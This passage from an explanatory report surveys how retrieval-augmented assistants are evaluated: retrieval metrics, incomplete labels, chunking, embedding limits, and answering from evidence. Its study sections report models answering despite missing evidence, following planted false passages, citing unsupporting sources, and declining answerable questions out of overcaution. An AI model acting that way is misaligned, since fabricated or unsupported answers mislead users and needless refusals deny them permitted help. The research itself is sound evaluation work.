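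The two scores can also differ widely on large tests. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of search on the files of an invented company. On the smallest collection, keyword search put at least one gold chunk in its top five for 94.7% of the 470 answerable questions. Average recall was 75.1%, and the search found every gold chunk for only 56.4% of the questions. A vendor could quote any of these three figures as the accuracy of its search.

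Some studies also score the order of the results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives a question 1 point if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the points across all questions.

### Why the labels are never complete

The easiest way to get labels is to write questions from the documents. At Dell, Medrano and colleagues used software to write 115 support questions from knowledge base articles and counted the article behind each question as the right result. But another article may answer the question just as well, and a search gets no credit for returning it.

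Human grading costs more. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, Taiwo and Yusoff (2026) used pooling at the gas company Nigeria LNG. They ran 60 questions through four versions of a search, merged the top ten results from each, and had people grade every passage in the pool as irrelevant, partly relevant or highly relevant. Passages that none of the four versions found stay ungraded, and testers normally count those as irrelevant, so a fifth version that found them would lose points even if they were relevant.

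Language models can grade far more passages than people can, but they don't yet agree well with people. Five groups submitted 36 sets of automatic judgments to the 2025 RAG track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems organised by the US standards institute NIST. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that the best had agreement fractions of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human assessors.

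*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines false misses, where the labels mark a search as failed although it returned text containing the answer. For a search that fused several rankings, the answer came from a near-copy of a gold document in 14% of the false misses and from another chunk of the same page in 13%. In another 41%, it came from a passage that the test's builders had collected as a plausible wrong result for the same question. The better a search is at finding such text, the more the labels understate its performance.

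A company's live collection is harder still to label. In *Re:CAP*, a JPMorgan study, Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) explain that a production index can hold a hundred million passages or more and changes continuously as staff add, edit and withdraw documents. Pooled labels would need redoing after every change to the index, the embedding model or the ranking. Private systems typically have no labels for individual questions.

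Their alternative looks for what a search missed. A model lists the topics that the first answer and its passages cover, writes five questions about related topics they leave out, and runs those questions through the same search. Another model keeps the documents that add something, and the loop repeats up to three times. They tested the method on TREC-COVID, a public collection of medical papers with unusually thorough labels. Of the gold documents the method recovered, 21.2% were absent from the top 500 results of keyword, embedding and hybrid search combined.

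Three people then judged 123 documents, mostly from TREC-COVID, that all three searches had missed, without knowing how the software had graded them. They found that 78.9% added relevant information the original answer lacked, as did 73.9% of 180 documents from live traffic. This is good evidence that working searches miss useful material, though an answer can lack a fact without being wrong. An audit takes 250 to 500 model calls per question and cost a median of $1.68 to $1.79 in two live systems, so it suits occasional samples.

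The method might not have helped Niamh. If the search had returned only the old handbook, "Dublin parental leave" would already be on the list of covered topics. The grading model can mark a new document as contradictory, and the software then discards it. The current Irish policy contradicts the handbook, so the software could well discard it too.

### Chunking and hybrid search

Taiwo and Yusoff used 60 documents, of which 20 were mostly text, such as safety procedures, 20 were mostly tables, and 20 were piping and instrumentation diagrams (engineering drawings of a plant). They split the documents into passages in four different ways and searched each version using embeddings.

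| Way of splitting | Chunks in the index | MRR, all documents | MRR, piping diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows of 512 characters | 4,014 | 0.575 | 0.070 |
| At paragraph breaks, then finer ones | 2,637 | 0.589 | 0.049 |
| Where the meaning changes | 10,685 | 0.557 | 0.070 |
| At headings | 911 | 0.644 | 0.106 |

Splitting at headings most often put a relevant chunk near the top of the results. It also produced less than a quarter as many chunks as splitting the same text into fixed windows, so each chunk held on average more than four times as much of the text and was more likely to contain the answer. Because every version returned the same number of chunks, some of the advantage may come from giving the model more text, which the company pays for with every question.

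*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) is a much larger comparison with a similar weakness. It tested 36 ways of splitting documents on six subjects with five embedding models. Pairs of paragraphs did best, ranking a relevant passage first for about 24% of questions, compared with 2% to 3% for fixed character windows. But those windows held only 100 characters, little more than a line of print, while OpenAI's default chunk is roughly thirty times as long. The grader, the open model Mixtral-8x22B, checked each chunk against a full reference answer, which a single line will rarely support. The result is a good reason to avoid tiny chunks but weak evidence about fixed windows of ordinary length.

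Splitting can also destroy an answer before any search. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) cut paragraphs into chunks of 80 tokens and discarded leftovers of 20 tokens or fewer, a common way to remove fragments. For 23 of 500 questions, no remaining chunk contained the answer. With chunks of 140 tokens, the number fell to 3.

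Combining keyword and embedding search helps in some tests. On 98 questions that each needed two Wikipedia passages, Joshi and colleagues' hybrid search found 86.4% of those passages in its top 500 results, against 77.3% for embedding search alone. On another 100 questions, the same hybrid found 77.2%, while a stronger OpenAI embedding model alone found 85.4%. Adding keyword search can therefore help less than replacing a weak embedding model, although the margins of error overlap slightly in both comparisons. All these figures are for the top 500 results, whereas an ordinary prompt holds about ten.

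The size of the collection made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues kept 500 questions and their gold documents fixed while growing the collection from 1,144 documents to 511,959. Qwen3.6-27B wrote all the answers from the top five chunks. Its score for correct and complete answers fell from 74.7 to 50.5 out of 100 with keyword search, and from 58.1 to 29.9 with embedding search. A pilot on one department's files can therefore look much better than the same system will on the whole company's.

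Keyword search had some advantages in this test, because the invented company's questions often contain exact names and the embedding model was small. Keyword search still led by 63.9 to 51.8 when the researchers reworded about 150 questions on the smallest collection. Letting a model run keyword searches repeatedly, a form of agentic RAG, scored 69.4 on 150 questions over the full collection, against 54.8 for a single keyword search, but used about 17 times as many tokens.

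### Whether a second search survives the cut

To find more passages, many companies run a second search with a reworded question and merge the two result lists by reciprocal rank fusion. Medrano and colleagues tested whether the additional passages remained at the end of the process. Their baseline ran the user's question through a hybrid search and a reranker, then kept the top ten chunks. The fused version also ran a model-written paraphrase through the same search and reranker, merged the two reranked lists and kept ten chunks. They repeated the test with three different instructions for writing the paraphrase.

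With the baseline, the right article was among the final ten chunks for 58 or 59 of the 115 questions. With fusion, the number fell to 55, 53 or 51, depending on the instruction. With two of the instructions, the lists shared only about one chunk, which left roughly 15 distinct sources for ten places, so each new one that got in displaced another. Many of the new chunks repeated neighbouring articles or gave partly conflicting advice. Reranking the merged list against the paraphrase instead of the user's own words cut the share of questions with the right article in first place from about 30% to between 8% and 16%.

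Fusion did slightly better on the top three chunks, which were the ones passed to the model. At best it succeeded on 47 questions, compared with 42 without it. The p-value was 0.125, consistent with six questions gained and one lost, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The second search also made retrieval about a fifth slower.

Medrano and colleagues conclude that reranking and truncation cancelled out the extra recall. They give no figures for the rise in recall before reranking, so it is hard to tell how much there was to lose. The labels may also be too strict, since a near-duplicate article with the same answer counts as a miss. A company with a similar set-up still has little reason to use the fused search, because it was slower and no measured gain could be distinguished from chance.

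### Why a better search can leave answers no better

In Muthyam's test of 500 questions, retrieving more chunks improved the search but eventually made the answers worse. As the number of retrieved chunks increased from two to five, the hit rate rose from 72.6% to 83.4%. The share of answers that exactly matched the expected one rose from 45.5% to 48.1% at three chunks, then fell to 36.7% at five.

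A short formula explains how this can happen. Let r be the hit rate, g the chance of a right answer when the passage is among the results, and h the chance of a right answer when it isn't. Every question falls into one of the two groups, so the share of right answers is:

A = r·g + (1 − r)·h

Suppose an assistant finds the right passage for 80 of 100 questions, answers 90% of those correctly, and gets 10% of the rest right from memory or luck. Then r = 0.8, g = 0.9 and h = 0.1, so A = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Its developers then send the model more passages, and r rises to 0.9. If the extra text makes the model a little worse at picking out the right sentence, so that g falls to 0.8, then A = 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73. The assistant now gives one fewer right answer per hundred questions, even though it finds the right passage more often.

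If g stays fixed, each extra point of hit rate raises accuracy by g − h points, or 0.8 here. The wider search improves accuracy only if g stays above about 0.81. But g may fall even if the model does as well as before on every question whose passage the narrower search found, because the questions whose passages only the wider search finds may be harder to answer.

Muthyam told the model to answer only from the passages or reply that the answer wasn't there, so h was probably small. Taking it as zero gives a rough value for g:

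| Chunks retrieved | Hit rate (r) | Exact answers (A) | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 45.5% | 63% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 48.1% | 62% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 40.8% | 51% |
| 5 | 83.4% | 36.7% | 44% |

The drop is steep, probably in large part because the model is old. Muthyam used FLAN-T5-base, a small model from 2022 with a limit of 512 tokens, and the average prompt with five chunks was already 470 tokens long. The question came after the passages, so if the software shortened prompts that were too long, it may have cut the question. Muthyam mentions truncation as one possible cause. Current models accept far longer prompts, so these values of g shouldn't be used to estimate theirs.

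Incomplete labels also distort the formula's inputs. If a search returns an unlabelled passage that contains the answer, the tester records a miss, which makes r too low. If the model then answers correctly, the tester attributes the answer to memory or luck, which makes h too high.

### A limit on single-vector embeddings

An ordinary embedding search gives each chunk a single vector of d numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked whether d numbers are enough for every possible set of k documents, out of n, to be the top result for some question. They required each document in the set to beat every document outside it by a margin of at least 2γ, and proved that this is possible only if:

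d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required margin means that the query vectors of any two sets are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around these vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of the small ones.

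With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, each vector needs at least 52 numbers for a search to be able to return every possible top ten, 425 for every top hundred and 3,296 for every top thousand. Common embeddings have a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, so the proven limit is no obstacle for an assistant that puts ten passages in its prompt. Weller and colleagues argue that the real requirement is much higher. When they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, with no language involved, they needed more than 18 numbers per vector to cover every pair among 100 documents, while the theorem requires at least 4. Extrapolating from small tests, they estimate that vectors of 1,024 numbers would fail to cover every pair at around 4 million documents, though no company's staff will ever ask for every combination.

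The LIMIT test contains 50,000 short documents, each listing the things one invented person likes. Questions such as "who likes apples?" each have two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into the top 100 results. In a smaller version with only the 46 documents that answer at least one question, the best model's top two results included less than 60% of the right documents, although vectors of 12 numbers are enough for a perfect score.

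The theorem therefore can't explain these failures. To find the cause, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors fixed on 20 datasets and calculated a recall that an ideal query vector could reach. It was above 95% on nearly all of them. Real models, including ones trained further on similar questions, rarely got past 50%. A query vector that would find the right passages usually exists, but the models have difficulty producing it from the question.

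Keyword search avoids the limit because its vectors have, in effect, one position for every word in the vocabulary. It scored almost perfectly on LIMIT, where questions and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", keyword search's score fell by more than 89%, and the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 38.9%.

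Rerankers also avoid the limit, because they read the question and the text together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly. But on the 50,000-document version, the first search would miss most of the right documents, so they would never reach a reranker.

Multi-vector models store one vector per token and add up the best match for each token of the question. After training on part of LIMIT, one such model reached a recall of 0.998 on new questions, while a single-vector model with the same kind of training reached 0.068. Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections single vectors must grow exponentially to rank every relevant document first, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. Storing a vector for every token makes the index larger.

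### Faults in the collection

A search can also fail because of the documents, but there are far fewer measurements of this. If nobody wrote down the rule for new staff, no search will find it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect such gaps, because it probes only the documents that exist. The gaps don't usually lower the hit rate either, because testers normally write labels only for questions that some document answers.

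Outdated documents are a bigger problem for labels than for search. If Niamh's employer had built its test set in 2022, the old handbook would be the gold document for her question. A search today would score a hit for returning that handbook and a miss for returning only the current policy. Somebody has to review the labels whenever a policy changes.

Wang and colleagues built such faults into their invented company, where about 7.7% of documents are misfiled or are near-copies with outdated facts. They also picked out 326 documents on the right subject but with the wrong version, date or decision, and placed these traps in every collection, including the smallest. These faults make the test more realistic than most, but the researchers chose the 7.7% figure, so it isn't an estimate of the share of bad files in real companies. Because every collection contains the traps, the experiment can't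 show how many wrong answers they cause.

Duplicates take up space in the prompt. At Dell, a second copy of an article could displace one with new information. Conflicting documents do more harm because the model has to choose between them.

All four versions that Taiwo and Yusoff tested did badly on piping diagrams, with an MRR of 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.56 to 0.64 across the whole collection. The software had extracted the text from the drawings, but much of their meaning is in the layout, which a text embedding can't represent. Taiwo and Yusoff note that the small number of diagrams limited how high the scores could go, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They don't report separate results for the table-heavy documents, so their study doesn't measure how much scrambled tables hurt retrieval.

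None of these experiments measured the effect of wrong access rights. But Joshi and colleagues warn that an audit must search with the original user's permissions, because it could otherwise retrieve documents the user has no right to see.

### What laboratory scores leave out

A test set covers only the kinds of question its authors thought of. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical support assistant at a government agency that searches both old support tickets and official documents. After its builders trained the embedding model further on tickets, recall at ten rose from 66.3% to 85.0% for tickets but fell from 88.1% to 84.9% for documents. The team discovered the drop only after building a separate test for documents, because it had not shown up in the ticket test, the training curves (which plot the model's error as it learns) or casual use. A second round of training fixed it.

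An average hit rate also weights every question equally. Missing a safety procedure lowers it as much as missing a building guide, so two search systems with the same hit rate can pose very different risks.

Most of these tests also use questions that a person or model wrote while looking at the documents, and such questions tend to borrow the documents' words. From the Irish policy, a model would probably write something like "How many paid weeks off can staff in Ireland take after the birth of a child?", and keyword search would find the rule at once. Niamh asked about parental leave in the Dublin office, and the same search ranked the rule last. Medrano and colleagues report that in Dell's early deployments, users' short, vague questions often failed to bring up the right article even with a strong hybrid search.

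## Experiments on answering from the passages found

After the search returns passages, the model has to read them correctly and notice when they are inadequate. *Seven failure points when engineering a retrieval augmented generation system* (Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists seven faults drawn from three case studies. In four of them, the model receives the passages but overlooks the answer, ignores the required format, gives the wrong level of detail or leaves something out. Models have become much better at avoiding all four. Recent experiments concentrate on whether a model recognises missing, false or contradictory evidence, where progress has been more uneven.

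At this stage an assistant can go wrong in at least seven ways on Niamh's question about parental leave in Dublin.

| Failure | What Niamh might see |
|---|---|
| Answering without enough evidence | The prompt holds only the Berlin handbook, and the assistant replies "18 weeks" |
| Preferring trained-in knowledge | The policy gives 20 weeks, but the assistant replies "26 weeks", the length of Ireland's statutory maternity leave |
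| Distraction | A Berlin notice period turns up in the answer about Dublin |
| Missing a conflict | The passages give both 16 and 20, and the assistant mentions only 16 |
| Losing text in a long prompt | The rule is on page 90 of 200, and the assistant replies that it found none |
| Unsupported citation | "20 weeks" links to the 2022 handbook |
| Breaking one of several instructions | The answer is right, but runs to a page when the system prompt asked for two sentences |

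### Too little evidence to answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated errors caused by missing evidence from errors the model made despite having the evidence. A question has sufficient context if its passages contain enough to support a definite and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. The 2022 handbook alone is sufficient context for Niamh's question, although its answer of 16 weeks is out of date. The handbook and the current policy together are insufficient if neither is dated, because they contradict each other and nothing in them shows which one applies.

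The definition doesn't require an approved answer, so a company could apply it to live questions. The researchers labelled 115 questions and their passages by hand, then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. The model's labels matched the human labels 93% of the time. Searching the passages for the approved answer matched them 81% of the time, and it works only where an approved answer exists.

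They then used Gemini to sort about 1,450 questions from three public test sets by whether the supplied passages were sufficient to answer them. In one set, Musique, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. With sufficient context, the larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) usually answered correctly, but otherwise they gave a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer. With insufficient context, they still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some of those questions needed only a yes or no, and for others the model had learned the missing fact in training. A system that declines whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers.

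Joren and colleagues instead let the system decline to answer some questions. A small statistical model combines the sufficiency label with the LLM's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right into a risk score. The company chooses the score above which the assistant declines. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right.

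Suppose an assistant answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its developers make it decline the 30 with the highest risk scores, 20 of which it would have got wrong. Coverage falls to 70%, while selective accuracy rises to 86% (60 of 70). Wrong answers fall from 30 to 10, but 10 right answers are also lost. A better risk score reduces the number of right answers lost for each wrong one avoided. Adding the sufficiency label to the LLM's confidence raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by more than 5% at around 70% coverage on one test set, compared with using confidence alone. The label did not help the small model Gemma 2 27B on Musique, where it got only 18.4% of questions right.

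Retrieval also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model overconfident. But these rates cover all the questions, including those that the documents made answerable, so some of the fall is an improvement.

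*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring the two kinds of question separately. Its document collection is the wiki of the video game Minecraft as of 31 March 2025. Of its 1,000 questions, 700 have answers in that collection and 300 concern features that the wiki documented only later. On those 300, a model should admit that it lacks the information. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B answered that this was not a recognised item and so gave 0 points, when it gives 4. The paper calls such a reply a premise denial and counts it as a failure. A company assistant would make the same mistake if a Cork office opened after the last update of the index and the assistant insisted that there was no such office.

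They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, for a total of 40 configurations.

| Set-up | Admitted not knowing (300 unanswerable questions) | Accuracy (700 answerable questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five chunks | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches if the model asks for them | 46.4% | 69.3% |

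A single search therefore made models much better at recognising gaps, but letting them search again reversed part of that gain and barely improved accuracy. Retrieving ten chunks instead of five also lowered the rate at which models recognised gaps on average, and adding query rewriting and reranking lowered it for all 12 models tested. These common upgrades to a RAG system would have looked harmless on a test set containing only answerable questions.

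Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date had a detectable relation to how often a model admitted not knowing. Training a model to decline raises that rate, but it can also make the model decline answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Ordinary models can also be too cautious. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking declined 12% of the benchmark's main questions even though the evidence was there.

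The wrapper's settings can matter as much as the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study linked to the vendor CustomGPT.ai, compared that company's product with retrieval products from Google and OpenAI. In 54 trials where the search had found only weak evidence, Google's Gemini answered 53 times, OpenAI's product 12 times and CustomGPT.ai 9 times. The study attributes the difference to a policy each vendor had configured. Its link to CustomGPT.ai, whose product was the most cautious, is a reason to discount the ranking, but the gap between 53 and 12 is too wide to be noise.

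Tests on company material give the least encouraging results. For *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) at China Mobile took 491 questions from operational logs of businesses in China and built 983 samples from them. The samples cover six domains: energy, medicine, law, finance, web search and "party building", which covers internal regulations and policy. Each sample has a question, a list of instructions and a set of documents with a fault. The documents include irrelevant material in 447 samples, lack information the question needs in 227, and contradict each other in 309.

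Of the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 was best at declining when information was missing, but did so in only 42.7% of cases. Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6%. Explicit instructions on how to treat gaps and conflicts made a statistically detectable difference to how often models declined in only two of the 13. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but *DeclineCraft* found no trend by release date, which gives little reason to expect that newer models have solved the problem.

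### Trained-in knowledge against the document

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often a model follows a wrong document instead of the correct answer it learned in training. They first asked each model questions without documents and kept those it answered correctly. They then gave it a passage with one statement edited to support a particular wrong answer. In one example, the right answer is the video game Tomb Raider and the edited passage supports Uncharted.

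Each model received the passages under two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the passages as the primary source of truth even when they seemed mistaken, and the soft one let it rely on its own knowledge.

| Model | Adopted the false answer, strict instruction | Adopted the false answer, soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
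| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The figures are averages over three positions of the answer in the passage, on one set of trivia questions. Across all 15 systems and three question sets, the strict instruction raised the rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points. Six annotators checked 1,000 of the edited passages and found 88.1% sound on every criterion. Excluding the passages that failed a criterion made the gap slightly larger.

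In the strict column, GPT-5.6 repeated a planted error about one time in five. The other four times, it didn't simply give the document's answer, although its instructions put the document first. Both results are troubling for a company, because the second would be a mistake if the document held a new policy and the model had learned an old one. The test can't show how often this would happen with private facts such as leave allowances, on which a model has probably learned little that conflicts with the file. The risk is greater when a subject has a well-known public answer, such as statutory leave, and the company's own terms differ.

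Good models can also ignore the documents even when nothing in them conflicts with what the models learned in training. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a team's entries in a contest on answering scientific questions from retrieved text. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on the official leaderboard than the team's own pipeline, which checked and corrected its citations. But when the retrieved text was noisy, the two models relied mainly on their training, and their groundedness scores fell sharply. Such answers may well be true, but readers can't confirm them from the sources given.

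### Irrelevant, conflicting and buried text

Irrelevant text is most harmful when it is close to the subject. Each *DeclineCraft* question opens with a short scenario, such as a player jumping a fence on horseback. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage that was related to the scenario but lacked the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tested said they didn't know more often. GPT-OSS 120B, asked about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, correctly declined to answer after one search. After further searches, it found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Employees also include background in their questions, so if Niamh mentions that her partner works in Berlin, the search is more likely to add Berlin's rules to the prompt.

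*EnterpriseRAG* is less useful for measuring distraction. On its 447 noisy samples, the documents supported 64% to 77% of the claims in the answers, depending on the model. Miao and colleagues didn't run the same questions with the irrelevant documents removed, so the scores may reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the noise.

The benchmark is stronger on conflicts. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the contradiction in 44.3% of the 309 conflict samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26.9% and GPT-4.1 in 18.5%. Instructions seem to help a good deal here, unlike with missing information. All 13 models recognised more conflicts in the samples whose instructions covered how to handle evidence. Miao and colleagues didn't assign those instructions at random, so other differences between the samples may account for part of the gain. Still, an instruction is easy to try, and a line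 in the system prompt telling the assistant to give both figures with their dates when passages disagree could be enough to show Niamh that 16 and 20 are both on file.

The position of the answer in a long prompt also used to affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues, in *Lost in the Middle* (2024), moved the passage with the answer up and down a list of documents and found that 2023 models did best when it came first or last. In the worst cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with the documents than without them. Position matters much less in newer tests with short evidence. With unedited passages, the seven commercial models that Zhou and colleagues tested under the strict instruction averaged 90.1% accuracy when the answer was near the beginning of the passage, 89.1% when it was in the middle and 91.5% when it was near the end.

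Position still has some effect. Given edited passages and the strict instruction, two models that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely adopted the false answer about 10 points more often when it was at the end of the passage than when it was in the middle. The study found no reliable difference between the beginning and the middle. This test moved the answer only within a single passage, so it can't establish that today's models use all parts of a 200-page prompt equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score on the small version of the LIMIT test can't establish this either, because that prompt held only 46 short documents.

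### Citations that don't support the claim

Writing a claim and attaching a source to it are partly separate operations inside a model. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who traced this in a retrieval-augmented model and found that the decision to cite a passage is separable from whether the passage was the source. The paper also cites a 2025 study of seven LLMs by Wu and colleagues, in which between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

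One remedy is to require an exact quotation, since ordinary software can check whether the words occur in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this on clinical claims. Under the most generous method of matching quotations to claims, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a quotation that passed the check for 98% to 100% of their claims, compared with 63% for GPT-4.1 mini and 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the newer models, including small ones such as GPT-5 mini (99.1%) and GPT-5.4 mini (96.5%), therefore rarely invent quotations. An exact quotation can still come from an outdated document, such as the 2022 handbook that gives 16 weeks.

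References without quotations are still unreliable. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions, and nearly all the papers they cited existed. A grading model that read each paper's title and abstract judged that 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations fully supported the claim, 46% partly supported it, and 13% pointed to the wrong paper. The share pointing to the wrong paper was 20% for Qwen3.6 and 57% for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations. A second grader found a lower share for the first two models and a higher one for GLM-5.1. Some papers marked wrong may support the claim in their full text, which neither grader saw.

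An assistant that cites sources more often is also not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, and answered 93.7% of questions correctly. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of responses and answered 85.0% correctly. Six models are too few to rule out a modest link between citation frequency and accuracy.

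### Keeping every instruction at once

The best-known result of *EnterpriseRAG* is that the top-scoring model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, followed 84% of individual instructions but followed all of them in only 27% of its answers. Both figures are for the 447 samples with irrelevant documents. The instructions cover the assistant's role and audience, the form of the answer (length, layout, forbidden words) and the handling of evidence, such as citing sources or reporting gaps.

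Miao and colleagues call the 57-point difference an "orchestration gap" and treat it as a weakness in combining instructions. Most of it is arithmetic. Each question in the benchmark carries 8.4 instructions on average, and an answer counts as fully compliant only if it breaks none. If a model keeps each instruction with probability p, independently of the others, it keeps all n with probability:

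P(all kept) = pⁿ

For p = 0.838 and n = 8.4 this gives 0.227, so about 23% of answers would follow every instruction even if having many instructions made none of them harder to follow. For other models, the same calculation gives results close to the scores Miao and colleagues measured.

| Model | Single instructions kept | All kept, predicted by pⁿ | All kept, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 83.8% | 22.7% | 26.8% |
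| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 22.4% | 26.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 15.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 9.4% | 12.3% |

The measured figures are all slightly higher than the predictions, as one would expect if failures cluster in difficult samples and answers with few instructions are easier to get entirely right. The table can be explained without assuming that models are also worse at handling several instructions at once. Even so, a model would have to follow 98.8% of individual instructions for nine answers in ten to be fully compliant. To reach nine in ten, developers can shorten the list of instructions or have the wrapper enforce what code can check, such as length and layout, and leave the rest to the model.

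A strict score also magnifies grading mistakes. Miao and colleagues checked some instructions with code and others with an LLM judge. If this grading wrongly failed 2% of instructions, about 16% of perfect answers would not get full marks.

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026), a study by the customer-service software company Yellow.ai, found that models often failed to follow instructions. The study tested 13 models on 600 questions from business use, with passages and detailed instructions for roles such as IT support agent. GPT-5 broke 660 instructions, or 1.1 per answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash broke 1,330, or 2.2 per answer. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, ranking third.

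The study's accuracy figures need more caution. It counts 88% of GPT-5's answers as correct, and its definition of "correct" includes following all instructions. By that definition, all 660 instruction violations would have to fall in the other 12% of answers, about nine in each incorrect answer. More likely, the grader ignored the instructions when judging correctness.

### Groundedness scores of current models

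How grounded an LLM's answers appear depends heavily on the test. Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a score for answering from a supplied document. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports the share of answers to legal questions that contain hallucinations for different combinations of search and model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tests six versions of one pipeline on 76 questions each and reports the average faithfulness of their answers. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and its close successor GPT-5.1.

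| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The FACTS Leaderboard* | GPT-5 | 69.6% accuracy |
| *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* | GPT-5 with keyword search | Hallucinations in 20.1% of answers on data protection and 8.3% on a second legal dataset |
| Tripathi and colleagues | GPT-5 | Hallucinations in 3% of answers |
| *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* | GPT-5.1 | Average faithfulness above 0.96 |

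A vendor could truthfully advertise a hallucination rate of either 3% or 20% for GPT-5, because the two figures measure different things. If a test scores whole answers, one unsupported claim makes a long answer count as a failure, even when 96% of its claims are supported. The rates reported for GPT-4.1 vary as much. Tripathi and colleagues found hallucinations in 7% of its answers. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which uses another automatic grader, reports a rate of 11.9%. In *EnterpriseRAG*, the documents did not support 30% of GPT-4.1's claims.

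Scores from different years don't form a trend either. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first FACTS grounding test, with 1,719 examples, the best model scored 83.6%. A year later Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the newer leaderboard, and the score was probably lower because the test had become harder. Comparisons within one edition are safer. On the newer leaderboard, the more recent Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark as a whole but scored 69.0% on grounding, about five points lower, so an upgrade can make an assistant less faithful to the company's files even if it knows more.

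There is no single current figure for groundedness, because tests of 2026 models measure narrower abilities. The best of these models quote almost perfectly when told to and find a plainly stated answer about nine times in ten. They still adopt some planted errors, and at least two of them wrote from memory when the retrieved text was poor.

### Constructed faults and real questions

The researchers deliberately created most of the faults in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues edited passages to make them false, and an LLM wrote the Minecraft questions. Miao and colleagues started from real logs but found few gaps or conflicts in them, so they constructed 215 of the 227 gaps and 282 of the 309 conflicts.

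The failure rates therefore aren't error rates for a working assistant, which also depend on how often each fault occurs. Of the 486 *EnterpriseRAG* samples whose faults occurred naturally, 12 (2.5%) had a gap, compared with 23% of samples in the finished benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to decline in 57.3% of gap samples, so it would wrongly answer about 1.4% of questions at the first share and 13% at the second. Neither figure can be assumed to hold at another company, because Miao and colleagues filtered the questions they took from the logs, and a company that has indexed only half of its policies will have far more gaps.

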